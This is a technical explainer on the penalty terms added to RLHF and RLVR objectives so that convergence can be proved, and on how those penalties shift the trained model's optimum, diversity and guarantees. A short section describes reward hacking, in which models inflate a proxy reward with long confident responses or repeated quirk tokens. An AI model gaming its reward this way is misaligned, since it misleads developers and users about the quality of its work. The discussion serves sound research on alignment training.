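# Penalties added to make alignment training provably converge, and what they do to the trained model

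## Training objectives, penalties and convergence: the background

Alignment training adjusts a language model that already produces fluent text so that its responses are ones people want. Mathematically, it is an optimisation problem. The model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt (written π, or π_θ when the parameters θ matter). An objective assigns every policy a value, and an algorithm changes θ step by step to raise that value. A convergence theorem shows that these steps lead to the intended result, ideally the policy with the highest value. Such theorems are hard to prove for the objectives developers use, so theorists often subtract a penalty from the objective to make a proof possible. The penalty also changes which policy has the highest value, so the theorem applies to a different model from the one that maximises the original objective.

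In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied SAIL, an algorithm that trains a model on preferences between its own fresh responses. They could show that SAIL's objective has the curvature needed to prove convergence only in a small region around the starting parameters. So they subtracted a penalty on the distance from a fixed earlier model, and proved that the new objective has that curvature throughout a larger bounded set of parameters. They then trained models with and without the penalty. In one test, GPT-4 compared the responses of Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, with the preferred responses in a dataset of general instructions. Under plain SAIL, Phi-3 won 15% of the comparisons, tied 60% and lost 25%. With the penalty, it won 30%, tied 40% and lost 30%, and its average score deficit rose from 0.15 to 0.30. The results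 come without error bars, so the extra losses may be noise. Whether or not this is an improvement overall, a penalty added to give the objective more curvature had changed how the model answers.

### The objective

Most theory in this area starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out the basic recipe. Developers train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, and fit a reward model that predicts those judgements. Then they let the language model generate responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust θ to maximise

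$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here r(x, y) is the proxy reward for response y to prompt x, a score that at best correlates with what people want, and E_π[r] is its average over the prompts in a dataset and the responses that π gives to them. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed model, usually the one from just before reinforcement learning. KL measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and the coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in code, the reward is usually given once, at the end of the response, while the penalty is added at each token as the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

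Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. The program might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run unit tests on code. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same penalised objective for RLHF and RLVR, since only the source of the reward differs. The mathematics of the penalty is therefore the same for both, although many RLVR recipes omit it.

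### Entropy, KL and chi-squared

For a single prompt, the entropy of a policy is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \ln \pi(y).$$

The entropy H(π) of a policy π is zero when one response has all the probability and largest when all responses are equally likely. An entropy bonus adds τH(π) to the objective. With n possible responses, the KL divergence from π to the uniform distribution is ln n − H(π). Since ln n is constant, the bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with the uniform distribution as the reference policy.

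KL divergence comes in two directions, and they differ in whose responses they average over:

$$\text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad \text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}.$$

The chi-squared divergence squares the probability ratio instead of taking its logarithm:

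$$\chi^2(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi_\theta(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1.$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The table gives the penalty for each of two changes to the policy, with probabilities in the order (A, B).

| | Rare B becomes common: (0.99, 0.01) → (0.5, 0.5) | Common B nearly disappears: (0.5, 0.5) → (0.99, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the trained policy | 0.693 | 0.056 |
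| Reverse KL | 1.614 | 0.637 |
| Forward KL | 0.637 | 1.614 |
| Chi-squared | 24.25 | 0.96 |

Chi-squared is very large in the left column because B has become fifty times more likely and the formula squares that ratio. The right column matters more for diversity. As B's probability falls to zero, reverse KL rises only to 0.693 and chi-squared only to 1, while forward KL goes to infinity. A reverse KL penalty therefore lets a policy stop producing a response entirely if that raises the reward enough, but a forward KL penalty never does.

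These divergences are all f-divergences, each of which averages some convex function of the probability ratio. According to *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), theorists have mostly studied reverse KL. However, Wu and colleagues use "reverse KL" for KL(π_ref‖π_θ), which is more commonly called forward KL, as it is here, so it is safer to rely on the formula than the name.

### Concavity, strong concavity and the PL condition

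A function is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Such a function has no inferior peaks to get stuck on, but it can have long, almost flat stretches on which an algorithm crawls. Strong concavity excludes those. A function f is strongly concave with constant μ > 0 if, for all points a and b and every λ between 0 and 1,

$$f(\lambda a + (1-\lambda) b) \ge \lambda f(a) + (1-\lambda) f(b) + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\lambda(1-\lambda)\|a-b\|^2.$$

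For a smooth function, this means the graph bends downwards by at least μ in every direction. The function has one maximum, and gradient ascent reaches it quickly.

Many proofs need less than this. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires only that

$$\|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,(f^* - f(\theta)),$$

where f* is the best value. Wherever the value falls short of the best, the slope must be correspondingly steep. At a point with zero gradient the shortfall must be zero as well, so every stationary point is a global maximum. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, show that strong curvature implies PL with the same μ and that the converse fails: PL allows several maxima, and it does not need concavity at all.

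Karimi and colleagues' example, with the sign flipped for maximisation, is f(x) = −x² − 3 sin²(x), which peaks at x = 0. The second derivative, −2 − 6 cos(2x), is −8 there but +4 at x = π/2, where the graph bends upwards, so f is not concave. The slope, −2x − 3 sin(2x), is zero only at the peak, because the two terms could only cancel where |2x| ≤ 3, and in that range they have the same sign. The slope gets shallow around x = 2.19, where its size falls to about 1.54 while f is still 6.78 below its maximum. With their constant, μ = 1/32, PL requires a squared slope of at least 0.42 at that point, and it is actually 2.38.

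Karimi and colleagues note that typical deep networks have stationary points that are not optimal, so PL cannot hold across their whole parameter space. This is one reason theorists work with simpler policies. Wu and colleagues assume log-linear policies, in which the score of each response is a linear function of θ.

### Why expected reward is hard to climb

Language models turn scores θ into probabilities with the softmax function, π_θ(a) = exp(θ_a) / Σ_b exp(θ_b). Expected reward is a weighted sum of the rewards, with these probabilities as the weights, but it need not be concave in θ. Suppose response A earns 1 and response B earns 0, and let z be the score of A minus the score of B. Expected reward then equals the probability of A, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This S-shaped curve bends upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z, so it is not concave. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020),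 in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that concavity can fail even in one-step problems like this one, and *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) has a counterexample for tasks with a sequence of states.

The other difficulty is that the S is flat at both ends. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.01, where the policy is missing almost all the available reward. In general, the gradient with respect to the score of response a is π(a)(r(a) − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's average reward. If the policy puts nearly all its probability on one response, that response's reward is close to the average, so r(a) − r̄ is near zero. For every other response, π(a) is near zero. The gradient is therefore near zero for every response, however good the unlikely ones are. Mei and colleagues simulated three responses with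 rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), training came close to the best policy within 100 steps. Starting from (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), it moved towards a suboptimal response and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

An entropy bonus changes the slope in the two-response example to p(1 − p)(1 − τz). This puts the maximum at z = 1/τ, whereas without the bonus it lies infinitely far out, where the gradient vanishes. Both responses keep some probability at the new maximum, and Mei and colleagues rely on this to prove fast convergence. As they point out, the objective is still not concave in θ. It is strictly concave in π, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* uses strict concavity in π to prove that the penalised RLHF objective has a unique maximiser. But training updates θ, so concavity in π does not by itself guarantee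 that training reaches that maximiser.

Forward KL is unusual in being convex in θ itself. If the reference policy gives A probability p₀, then forward KL equals a constant minus p₀z plus ln(1 + e^z). Its second derivative is p(1 − p), which is positive everywhere, so subtracting forward KL always adds downward curvature. Reverse KL levels off at both ends of the z axis, so it cannot be convex in z. This difference is presumably why Wu and colleagues chose forward KL. The added curvature fades as z grows, which is one reason to keep the parameters within a bounded set.

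It is unclear how much any of this matters for language models. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, consider nearly deterministic policies rare in language models and identify a different cause of vanishing gradients. They prove that the gradient for a prompt shrinks with the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own responses, so a model whose responses are varied but equally bad gets almost no signal. Three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined had many prompts with this problem. Entropy regularisation was an inadequate fix, and a short supervised phase worked better. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs was enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. Their models, GPT-2 and T5-base, were tiny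 by current standards, and a policy late in a long reinforcement learning run is likely to be more concentrated than a pretrained one. But current practice has moved in the direction their results suggest. DAPO, a method for training reasoning models that Lambert describes, addresses the missing signal without a penalty by discarding prompts on which the sampled responses all succeed or all fail.

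### Three motives for a penalty

Some authors add a penalty to control behaviour. A policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives this as the reason for the KL term in RLHF. The early history fits this motive. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* that the first team to apply RLHF to language models picked a target distance from the reference policy and used a feedback controller to raise or lower the penalty weight β to hit it. Changing β during training leaves no fixed objective to prove a theorem about, but it can still control the distance. Opinions differ on how principled this control is. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* reads the penalised objective as a generalised Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that reading, the regularised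 optimum (the policy that maximises reward minus penalty) is exactly what one should want. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage from a wrong proxy but does not correct the proxy.

Penalties are also used to stabilise training. Large updates can ruin a training run, so proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, limits how far the policy moves within each iteration. It usually does so by clipping probability ratios, but one variant uses a KL penalty measured from the policy at the start of the iteration. The penalty's gradient is zero at that starting policy, which is updated every iteration, so the penalty slows training but does not by itself change where the policy ends up, as a penalty towards a fixed reference policy does. Recent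 practice has shifted towards controls whose reference point is updated during training. Lambert reports that the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 recipes have no KL penalty towards a reference policy. In his own team's TMax recipe for terminal agents, he reports, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero.

Another motive for adding a penalty is to make a theorem provable. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) is a simple example. Expected preference is linear in the policy, so adding a strongly convex function to it gives a strongly convex function, which the proof then uses. In *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) use entropy to obtain a form of the PL condition for log-linear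 policies, and they prove convergence for the regularised objective. Mei and colleagues, who view entropy as an aid to optimisation more than to exploration, say that the resulting optimum is biased and that much work remains to address this.

The formula alone does not show why a penalty was added. Wu and colleagues give all three motives for a single term. They introduce it to reshape the objective for a global guarantee, recommend the supervised model as the reference policy so that the trained model keeps its general capabilities, and suggest the previous iteration's policy as an alternative, to limit the size of each step. How to judge the shift in the optimum depends on the motive. If the aim is control, the shift is intended, and the question is whether it is the right size. If the aim is a proof, the shift is an unwanted side effect called regularisation bias (the gap between the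 regularised optimum and the optimum of the original objective), and someone has to show that it is small or harmless.

### Output diversity and reward hacking

The gap can appear in behaviour as well as in reward. Output diversity is how much the responses to one prompt differ in meaning, form or method of solution. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses the term "mode collapse" for the loss of diversity that occurs when a policy concentrates on a few high-reward responses and suppresses others that are equally valid. Maximising expected reward does not prevent this, because if two responses both earn a reward of 1, the objective has the same value however the probability is split between them. Entropy is only a rough measure of diversity, since ten rewordings of one joke can have high entropy but contain a single idea. *The One-Word Census* (2026) says that diversity metrics disagree because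 "diversity" covers both form and content. It also cites an earlier finding that common settings of KL-regularised RLHF specify a target with a single peak, so a penalty does not guarantee diversity.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the quality people intended stalls or falls. Lambert's examples include long, confident responses that score well without helping anyone, and rare tokens that a model repeats because of a quirk in the reward model. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. In reward hacking, the model gets better at the proxy, but the proxy is the wrong task. In an experiment he cites, Bai and colleagues (2022) split a preference dataset in half and fitted a reward model to each half. Training against one reward model raised the scores from both at first, but after about 150,000 samples the gains stopped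 carrying over to the other. A convergence theorem doesn't prevent reward hacking, because the reward in the theorem is the proxy. An algorithm that provably reaches the maximum of a flawed reward will find the flaws more reliably than one that gets stuck before reaching it.

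## Reading what the guarantee promises

A convergence theorem is often summarized in one line, such as "the algorithm converges linearly to the global optimum". How useful that guarantee is for a language model depends on the answers to four questions.

- Which optimum does training approach? If the proof relies on a penalty, it is nearly always the regularised optimum, and the error in the theorem is a shortfall in reward minus penalty rather than in reward.
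- Which policies does the theorem cover? Many proofs need a separate score for every response, or scores that are linear in fixed features. Neural networks satisfy neither condition.
- What do the authors assume? Exact gradients, known rewards and a reference policy that samples widely are common assumptions.
- At which penalty coefficients does the result hold? Some theorems allow any positive coefficient, but their constants become useless as it shrinks. Others hold only above a threshold.

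Converging "linearly" means that the error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step, so after t steps it is at most a constant multiple of e^(−Ct). C can be any positive number, however small, and if it is tiny, linear convergence can be slower in practice than sublinear convergence.

### How entropy changes the rate

Mei and colleagues analysed the same algorithm with and without an entropy bonus, which makes it easy to see what the bonus contributes. Their policies are tabular, meaning that each action in each state has its own score, and the algorithm follows the exact gradient, with no sampling noise. Take a single prompt with K possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1. Let δ be the shortfall in expected reward and a* the best response. Without entropy, they prove that

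$$\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]\| \ge \pi_\theta(a^*)\,\delta.$$

This is weaker than the PL condition. PL requires the squared gradient to be at least proportional to δ, whereas here it need only be proportional to δ², which is far smaller near the optimum. The multiplier is also the current probability of the best response rather than a constant, which is why it is called a non-uniform Łojasiewicz inequality. No proof could remove that dependence. For example, with rewards 5, 4 and 4 and probabilities 2ε, ½ − 2ε and ½, the shortfall is more than ½ for small ε, but the gradient has length at most 3ε.

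The convergence rate follows from the inequality. With a step size of 2/5, each update raises expected reward by at least a fifth of the squared gradient, so δ falls by at least π(a*)²δ²/5. Progress slows with the square of the shortfall, which gives

$$\delta_t \le \frac{5}{c^2\, t},$$

where c is the lowest probability that the best response has at any point in training. Mei and colleagues prove that c is positive, and that it is at least 1/K if training starts from the uniform policy. They also prove a lower bound. For large enough t, δ is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the difference in reward between the best and second-best responses. So 1/t is how fast this algorithm really converges, and a better proof could only improve the constants.

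With an entropy bonus, let δ̃ be the shortfall in reward plus bonus. The inequality becomes

$$\|\nabla_\theta\|^2 \ge 2\tau \left(\min_a \pi_\theta(a)\right)^2 \tilde\delta,$$

which is the PL condition with μ = τ(min π)². Each step now removes a fraction of δ̃ instead of a multiple of its square, so convergence is linear as long as the smallest probability stays away from zero.

Entropy also keeps each response's probability away from zero. The gradient for the score of response a is π(a) times the amount by which r(a) − τ ln π(a) exceeds the policy's average of the same quantity. As π(a) falls, −τ ln π(a) grows without limit, while the average can never exceed 1 + τ ln K. Once π(a) is below e^(−1/τ)/K, the gradient pushes the score back up. Without entropy, this push is absent and the probabilities of all inferior responses go to zero. Mei and colleagues prove that with entropy no probability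 falls below some positive constant c, and that δ̃ shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2τηct) for step sizes η up to 1/τ.

The theorem guarantees convergence for every τ > 0, but to softmax(r/τ) rather than to the policy with the highest reward. The constant c cannot exceed the smallest probability in softmax(r/τ), which typically shrinks like e^(−1/τ) as τ decreases. It also cannot exceed 1/K, where K is the number of actions. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. If each response counts as one action, c is at most 10^(−500), and the theorem guarantees no noticeable progress in any feasible number of steps. Real training may do much better than this bound, but the theorem would not explain why.

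### The two rates in a two-response example

In the earlier case, response A earns 1, response B earns 0, p is the probability of A, and z is A's score minus B's. With a step size of 2/5, one update changes z by 0.8 p(1 − p)(1 − τz). Without the entropy term, τ is 0, so the last factor is 1.

Without entropy, a run that starts from equal probabilities has a reward shortfall of about 0.014 after 100 steps, 0.0013 after 1,000 and 0.00013 after 10,000, which is the 1/t rate. With entropy, z approaches 1/τ, and close to that point the remaining distance shrinks by a fixed percentage per step. The table shows how long that distance takes to halve, and how long the run without entropy takes to bring B down to the same probability.

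| τ | Probability of B at the regularised optimum | Steps to halve the remaining distance to it | Steps without entropy to reach that probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 16 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 650 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 191,000 | 28,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000000021 | 8.4 billion | 610 million |

In every row, the run without entropy passes the regularised optimum before the run with entropy could complete one final halving. From this starting point, the entropy bonus never helps the policy reach a given expected reward sooner, because 1 − τz is below 1 whenever z is positive. Mei and colleagues allow larger steps when τ is small, which would cut the 191,000 to about 7,600, but the exponential dependence on 1/τ remains. With entropy, the policy does converge at a linear rate, but to a different and less demanding target, so the rate indicates little about how soon the reward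 gets high.

The entropy bonus slows the final rise in the best response's probability, but it speeds up training when that probability is very low. If A starts with a probability of 0.000045 (z = −10), then 1 − τz is 2 at τ = 0.1, and the policy reaches equal probabilities in about 14,600 steps instead of 27,600. This fits the three-response simulation described earlier, in which training without entropy spent thousands of steps near a suboptimal response.

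### Log-linear policies and other regularisers

Two papers from 2026 go beyond this setting. Chen and colleagues replace the table of scores with log-linear policies and allow continuous states and actions. Their PL constant depends on how strongly changes in θ affect the policy, which they measure with the smallest eigenvalue of an averaged Fisher information matrix. If θ grows without bound, the policy can become nearly deterministic and this eigenvalue can approach zero. So they look for features that make the KL penalty grow without bound as θ does. With such features, θ stays in a bounded region, because the reward is bounded and training never makes the regularised objective worse. The PL constant therefore stays positive.

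The proof also assumes that the algorithm is a continuous-time gradient flow with exact values. The features must be able to represent the regularised value of every action under every softmax policy, up to a constant for each state. In a one-step problem that value is the reward, so the reward would have to be linear in the same features that the policy uses. Not every reasonable set of features works. Chen and colleagues give a common set, piecewise-linear "hat" functions, for which the penalty does not grow without limit.

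A more basic obstacle for language models is that reverse KL has an upper limit when there are finitely many responses and the reference policy can produce all of them, so it cannot keep θ bounded in this way. Chen and colleagues note this limit for the tabular case, where their argument does not apply. Forward KL has no such limit, which is an advantage for someone who wants a proof.

*Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) changes both the penalty and the form of the policy. Softmax probabilities are the distribution that maximises the average score minus a KL divergence from the reference policy. Replacing KL with another f-divergence gives a different way of turning scores into probabilities, and the paper uses the same divergence as the penalty in training. This again gives an inequality whose constant depends on the smallest probabilities. To make the constant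 uniform, the paper adds a step after each update that raises any probability that has fallen too far below the reference policy's, and proves that this step never lowers the regularised objective. The policies are still tabular, but the gradients come from samples, the guarantee covers the final policy, and every constant is explicit.

Those constants confirm the pattern in the table. The PL constant is exponentially small for softmax with entropy, but only polynomially small for Tsallis divergences, which replace the logarithm in KL with a power α between 0 and 1. To come within ε of the highest unpenalised reward, Labbi and colleagues set the penalty coefficient in proportion to ε. Their bound on the number of samples then grows exponentially in 1/ε for softmax with entropy, and like ε^(−12) for the best choice of α. Even the polynomial bound is large, since at ε = 0.1 that term is 10^12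 before the other factors. These are upper bounds, so the method with the better bound may not perform better in practice. In tests with a modified PPO on two simple control tasks, values of α below 1 often beat standard PPO, but the best α varied with the task.

The theorem does not cover the chi-squared penalty, which corresponds to α = 2. Above α = 1, the matching policies can give some actions a probability of exactly zero, and they are no longer smooth functions of the scores. Even for the penalties the theorem covers, using the method on a language model would mean replacing the softmax in its output layer.

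### Fewer samples, but for the regularised optimum

Another kind of guarantee bounds the number of samples needed instead of the number of training steps. The standard model is a contextual bandit, in which a prompt arrives, the policy picks one response, and a noisy reward comes back. Without a penalty, finding a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that with a reverse KL penalty it takes on the order of 1/ε when ε is small enough, both for absolute ratings and for preference data. The proof assumes an oracle that returns the exact regularised optimum for any reward function. Mei and colleagues analyse the optimisation but assume that rewards are known exactly, so neither result covers both learning the rewards and optimising the policy.

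The saving comes from curvature. Suppose there are two responses, and the estimated difference between their rewards is off by 0.01. Without a penalty, the policy picks the response that looks better, and a wrong pick can cost up to 0.01. With a reverse KL penalty, the optimum for a given prompt is

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

which moves only slightly when r does. Because the regularised objective is flat at its maximum, the loss depends on the square of the error. For an error of e it is at most e²/(8β), which is 0.000125 for an error of 0.01 and β = 0.1. Estimation errors shrink like 1/√n with n samples, so the loss shrinks like 1/√n without the penalty and like 1/(βn) with it.

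The coefficient matters here too. Leaving out a factor for the number of candidate reward functions, Zhao and colleagues show that in the worst case any algorithm needs at least the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε² samples, up to a constant. The fast rate can therefore only help when ε is below β. At ε = 0.01, a coefficient of 0.1 gives 1,000 instead of 10,000, but a coefficient of 0.001 gives no saving. Their algorithm also needs at least D²/β² samples, where D² measures how badly a reward estimate can fail on some response even though it is accurate on average for the reference policy's own responses. With D² = 100 and β = 0.1, this initial cost is 10,000 samples, and the 1/ε term only takes over when ε is below 0.001. (The paper writes the coefficient as 1/η, so a large η in its formulas means a weak penalty.)

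All of these errors are shortfalls from the regularised optimum. Substituting the formula for π_β into the objective J(π), expected reward minus β times the KL penalty, gives

$$J(\pi_\beta) - J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The error is a distance from π_β, so a policy that earns more reward than π_β still counts as wrong. In the two-response example with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.5, the policy that always gives the better response has an error of 0.063, while π_β, which has an error of zero, gives the worse response 12% of the time.

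Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that earlier analyses of KL-regularised algorithms reached only the 1/ε² rate when they measured performance by plain reward, and that the fast rate appeared when researchers switched to measuring the regularised objective. Their own results concern regret, the total shortfall over T rounds of choosing among K options. If β is above roughly √(K/T), regularised regret grows only like (K/β) log² T. For smaller β, it grows like √(KT), as it does with no penalty. They warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may do poorly on ordinary regret. In the two-response example, a policy that sits exactly at π_β for β = 0.5 has zero regularised regret over 100,000 rounds but gives up about 11,900 units of reward. A good bandit algorithm without a penalty would give up on the order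 of √(KT), or about 450.

A small enough β makes π_β nearly optimal in reward. But to bring the reward within ε of the best, β has to shrink roughly in proportion to ε, which turns 1/(βε) back into 1/ε². The fast rate therefore speeds up learning the regularised optimum but not the best policy, so it helps only someone who wants the regularised optimum for its own sake.

The same trade-off appears with forward KL. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gave the first 1/ε bounds for learning with this penalty from a fixed dataset that has to cover only one suitable policy well. It also showed that the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak.

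### A trap at every penalty strength

Several of the optimisation results above depend on the PL condition, which those papers derive for policies with a simple form. Some papers assume it for neural policies without proof, which is risky. An earlier analysis by Gaur and other co-authors, for example, studied bilevel training, in which a reward model learns while the policy adapts to it, and assumed that PL holds with one constant for all parameters. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) gives a smooth policy for which that assumption fails at every positive KL coefficient.

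The example has a single state and two actions. Action 1 earns u ≥ 0, action 0 earns nothing, and the reference policy is uniform. One parameter θ controls the probability of action 1:

$$p(\theta) = \frac12 + \frac{\cos\theta + \tfrac12\cos 2\theta}{6}.$$

As θ goes around the circle, p peaks at 3/4 when θ = 0, falls to 3/8 at θ = ±2π/3, and has a lower peak of 5/12 at θ = π. Both actions always have a probability of at least 1/4, and all the derivatives of the log-probabilities are bounded, so the policy is mathematically well behaved.

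The regularised objective is u·p minus β times the KL divergence from the uniform policy. Its derivative with respect to p, u − β ln(p/(1 − p)), is positive whenever p is below ½, because raising p there increases the reward and reduces the penalty. At θ = π, p is 5/12 and every small change of θ lowers it, so this point is a strict local maximum of the objective (a local minimum in the paper, which minimises a cost). The best p is at least ½, and other values of θ come closer to it. Gaur and colleagues prove that the objective at θ = π is at least u/12 + 0.014β below its best value. With u = β = 1, it is 0.403 at θ = π and 0.620 at its best.

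Gradient ascent with small steps ends at θ = π from a third of the circle. Everywhere between θ = 2π/3 and θ = 4π/3, p is below ½, so ascent raises p and ends at π. A stronger penalty doesn't help, and it raises the guaranteed loss.

The objective is still strictly concave in the probabilities, like the penalised RLHF objective. Training can get stuck because p does not move in a single direction as θ increases; it rises and falls. Tabular softmax avoids this problem because every response has its own score, and raising that score alone always raises the response's probability. A penalty on probabilities can add curvature in probability space, but it cannot change how p depends on θ.

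Gaur and colleagues also give an example closer to real networks, in which a network with at least two hidden layers and tanh activations adjusts the reference policy's log-probabilities. When all the hidden weights are zero, the network reproduces the reference policy exactly, and the gradient is zero in every weight whatever the penalty coefficient. If any other setting of the weights does better, PL fails on every region that contains both settings. This is a milder problem than the trap. In the paper's smallest instance, the zero point is a saddle, and a small change to both weights in the same direction improves the objective. Also, nobody starts training a language model from zero weights. These examples show that smoothness, positive probabilities and a KL penalty are not enough to justify assuming PL. They do not show that language-model training gets stuck, and they do not contradict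 theorems that assume PL as a separate condition.

### Curvature near the starting policy

In place of a global condition, Gaur and colleagues prove curvature in a ball around the initial parameters, where the policy equals the reference policy. They start from an assumption about that single point. Let F(s, a) be the network's adjustment to the log-probability of action a in state s. They require that

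$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)}\big(\nabla_\theta F(s,a)\big)\right] \succeq \lambda I$$

for some λ > 0. In words, a small move in any parameter direction must change how the policy ranks some actions relative to others. The zero-weight network fails this test because its gradients all vanish. So does any network with redundant parameters, since some directions then leave every probability unchanged. Gaur and colleagues deal with redundancy by letting the weights vary only through a fixed, limited number of coordinates.

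The proof then extends outwards from the starting point, where reverse KL is zero and its curvature is at least proportional to λ. Because the curvature changes smoothly, it stays above half of that bound within a ball of some radius R. The reward can add curvature in the wrong direction, but only by a bounded amount, so a large enough β outweighs it. The regularised objective is then strongly concave in the ball, with a constant proportional to β, and has exactly one optimum there. A second lower limit on β puts this optimum within R/4 of the start. Finally, the proof shows that the training updates stay in the ball with high probability, which is necessary because the curvature bound is established only there.

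The trap example has a region of this kind around θ = 1.2, where p is ½ and changes with θ. For large β, the best policy nearby is close to uniform, and training that starts in this region never gets near θ = π.

This result requires a strong penalty, whereas the theorem of Mei and colleagues allows any positive τ. The result covers the best regularised policy near the reference policy, which may not be the best regularised policy overall unless PL also holds on a larger region. The guarantee for the reward model is even weaker. About 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, reduce the expected squared gradient of its objective to order ε, so training reaches a nearly stationary point, but not necessarily a good one. Lowering β to let the model move further from its starting point eventually takes training outside the range this result covers, and recent recipes that set β to zero are already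 outside it.

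## Working out where the penalty moves the best policy

Most of the guarantees above are of convergence to the regularised optimum, so anyone choosing a penalty needs to know what that policy looks like. Short formulas give it exactly for a single prompt when the policy can take any probabilities. A neural network shares its parameters between prompts and may be unable to match the formulas, but they show what it is being trained towards.

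### One condition, four formulas

A single argument covers all four penalties. Let t(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which the policy has changed the probability of response y. An f-divergence penalty is then a coefficient β times the average of f(t) over the reference policy's responses. If the policy moves a little more probability onto y, the objective changes at the rate r(y) − βf′(t(y)). At the optimum this rate must be the same number, λ, for every response that has positive probability. Otherwise, moving probability from a response with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would raise the objective. So

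$$r(y) - \beta f'(t(y)) = \lambda.$$

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) solves this equation for seven divergences. The table lists the ones that matter here. κ is the coefficient for chi-squared, and Z and λ are the constants that make the probabilities add up to 1.

| Penalty | f(t) | Regularised optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | t ln t | π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z |
| Entropy bonus | t ln t, with a uniform reference | exp(r/τ) / Z |
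| Forward KL | −ln t | γ · π_ref / (λ − r) |
| Chi-squared | t² − 1 | π_ref · max(0, (r − λ)/(2κ)) |

For reverse KL, *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives an alternative proof that doesn't use calculus. By the identity from the previous section, the objective is lower at any policy π than at π_β by β·KL(π‖π_β). This gap is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π_β is the only maximiser.

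*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the reverse KL penalty into an entropy bonus and a bonus for responses that are likely under the reference policy, π_ref. A plain entropy bonus keeps only the first part. The entropy formula therefore doesn't contain π_ref, and nothing in it favours fluent text over random tokens.

For forward KL, λ has to be larger than the highest reward. Multiplying the formula by λ − r and adding up over all responses gives λ = r̄ + γ, where r̄ is the trained policy's average reward. A response whose reward equals that average therefore keeps exactly its reference probability. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, found that the share of its search that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, gives to each move approximates this formula. They call the penalty "reversed" KL. *KL-Regularized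 RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) has the same formula with several reference models combined into one, but writes the coefficient as 1/γ, so a large γ there means a weak penalty.

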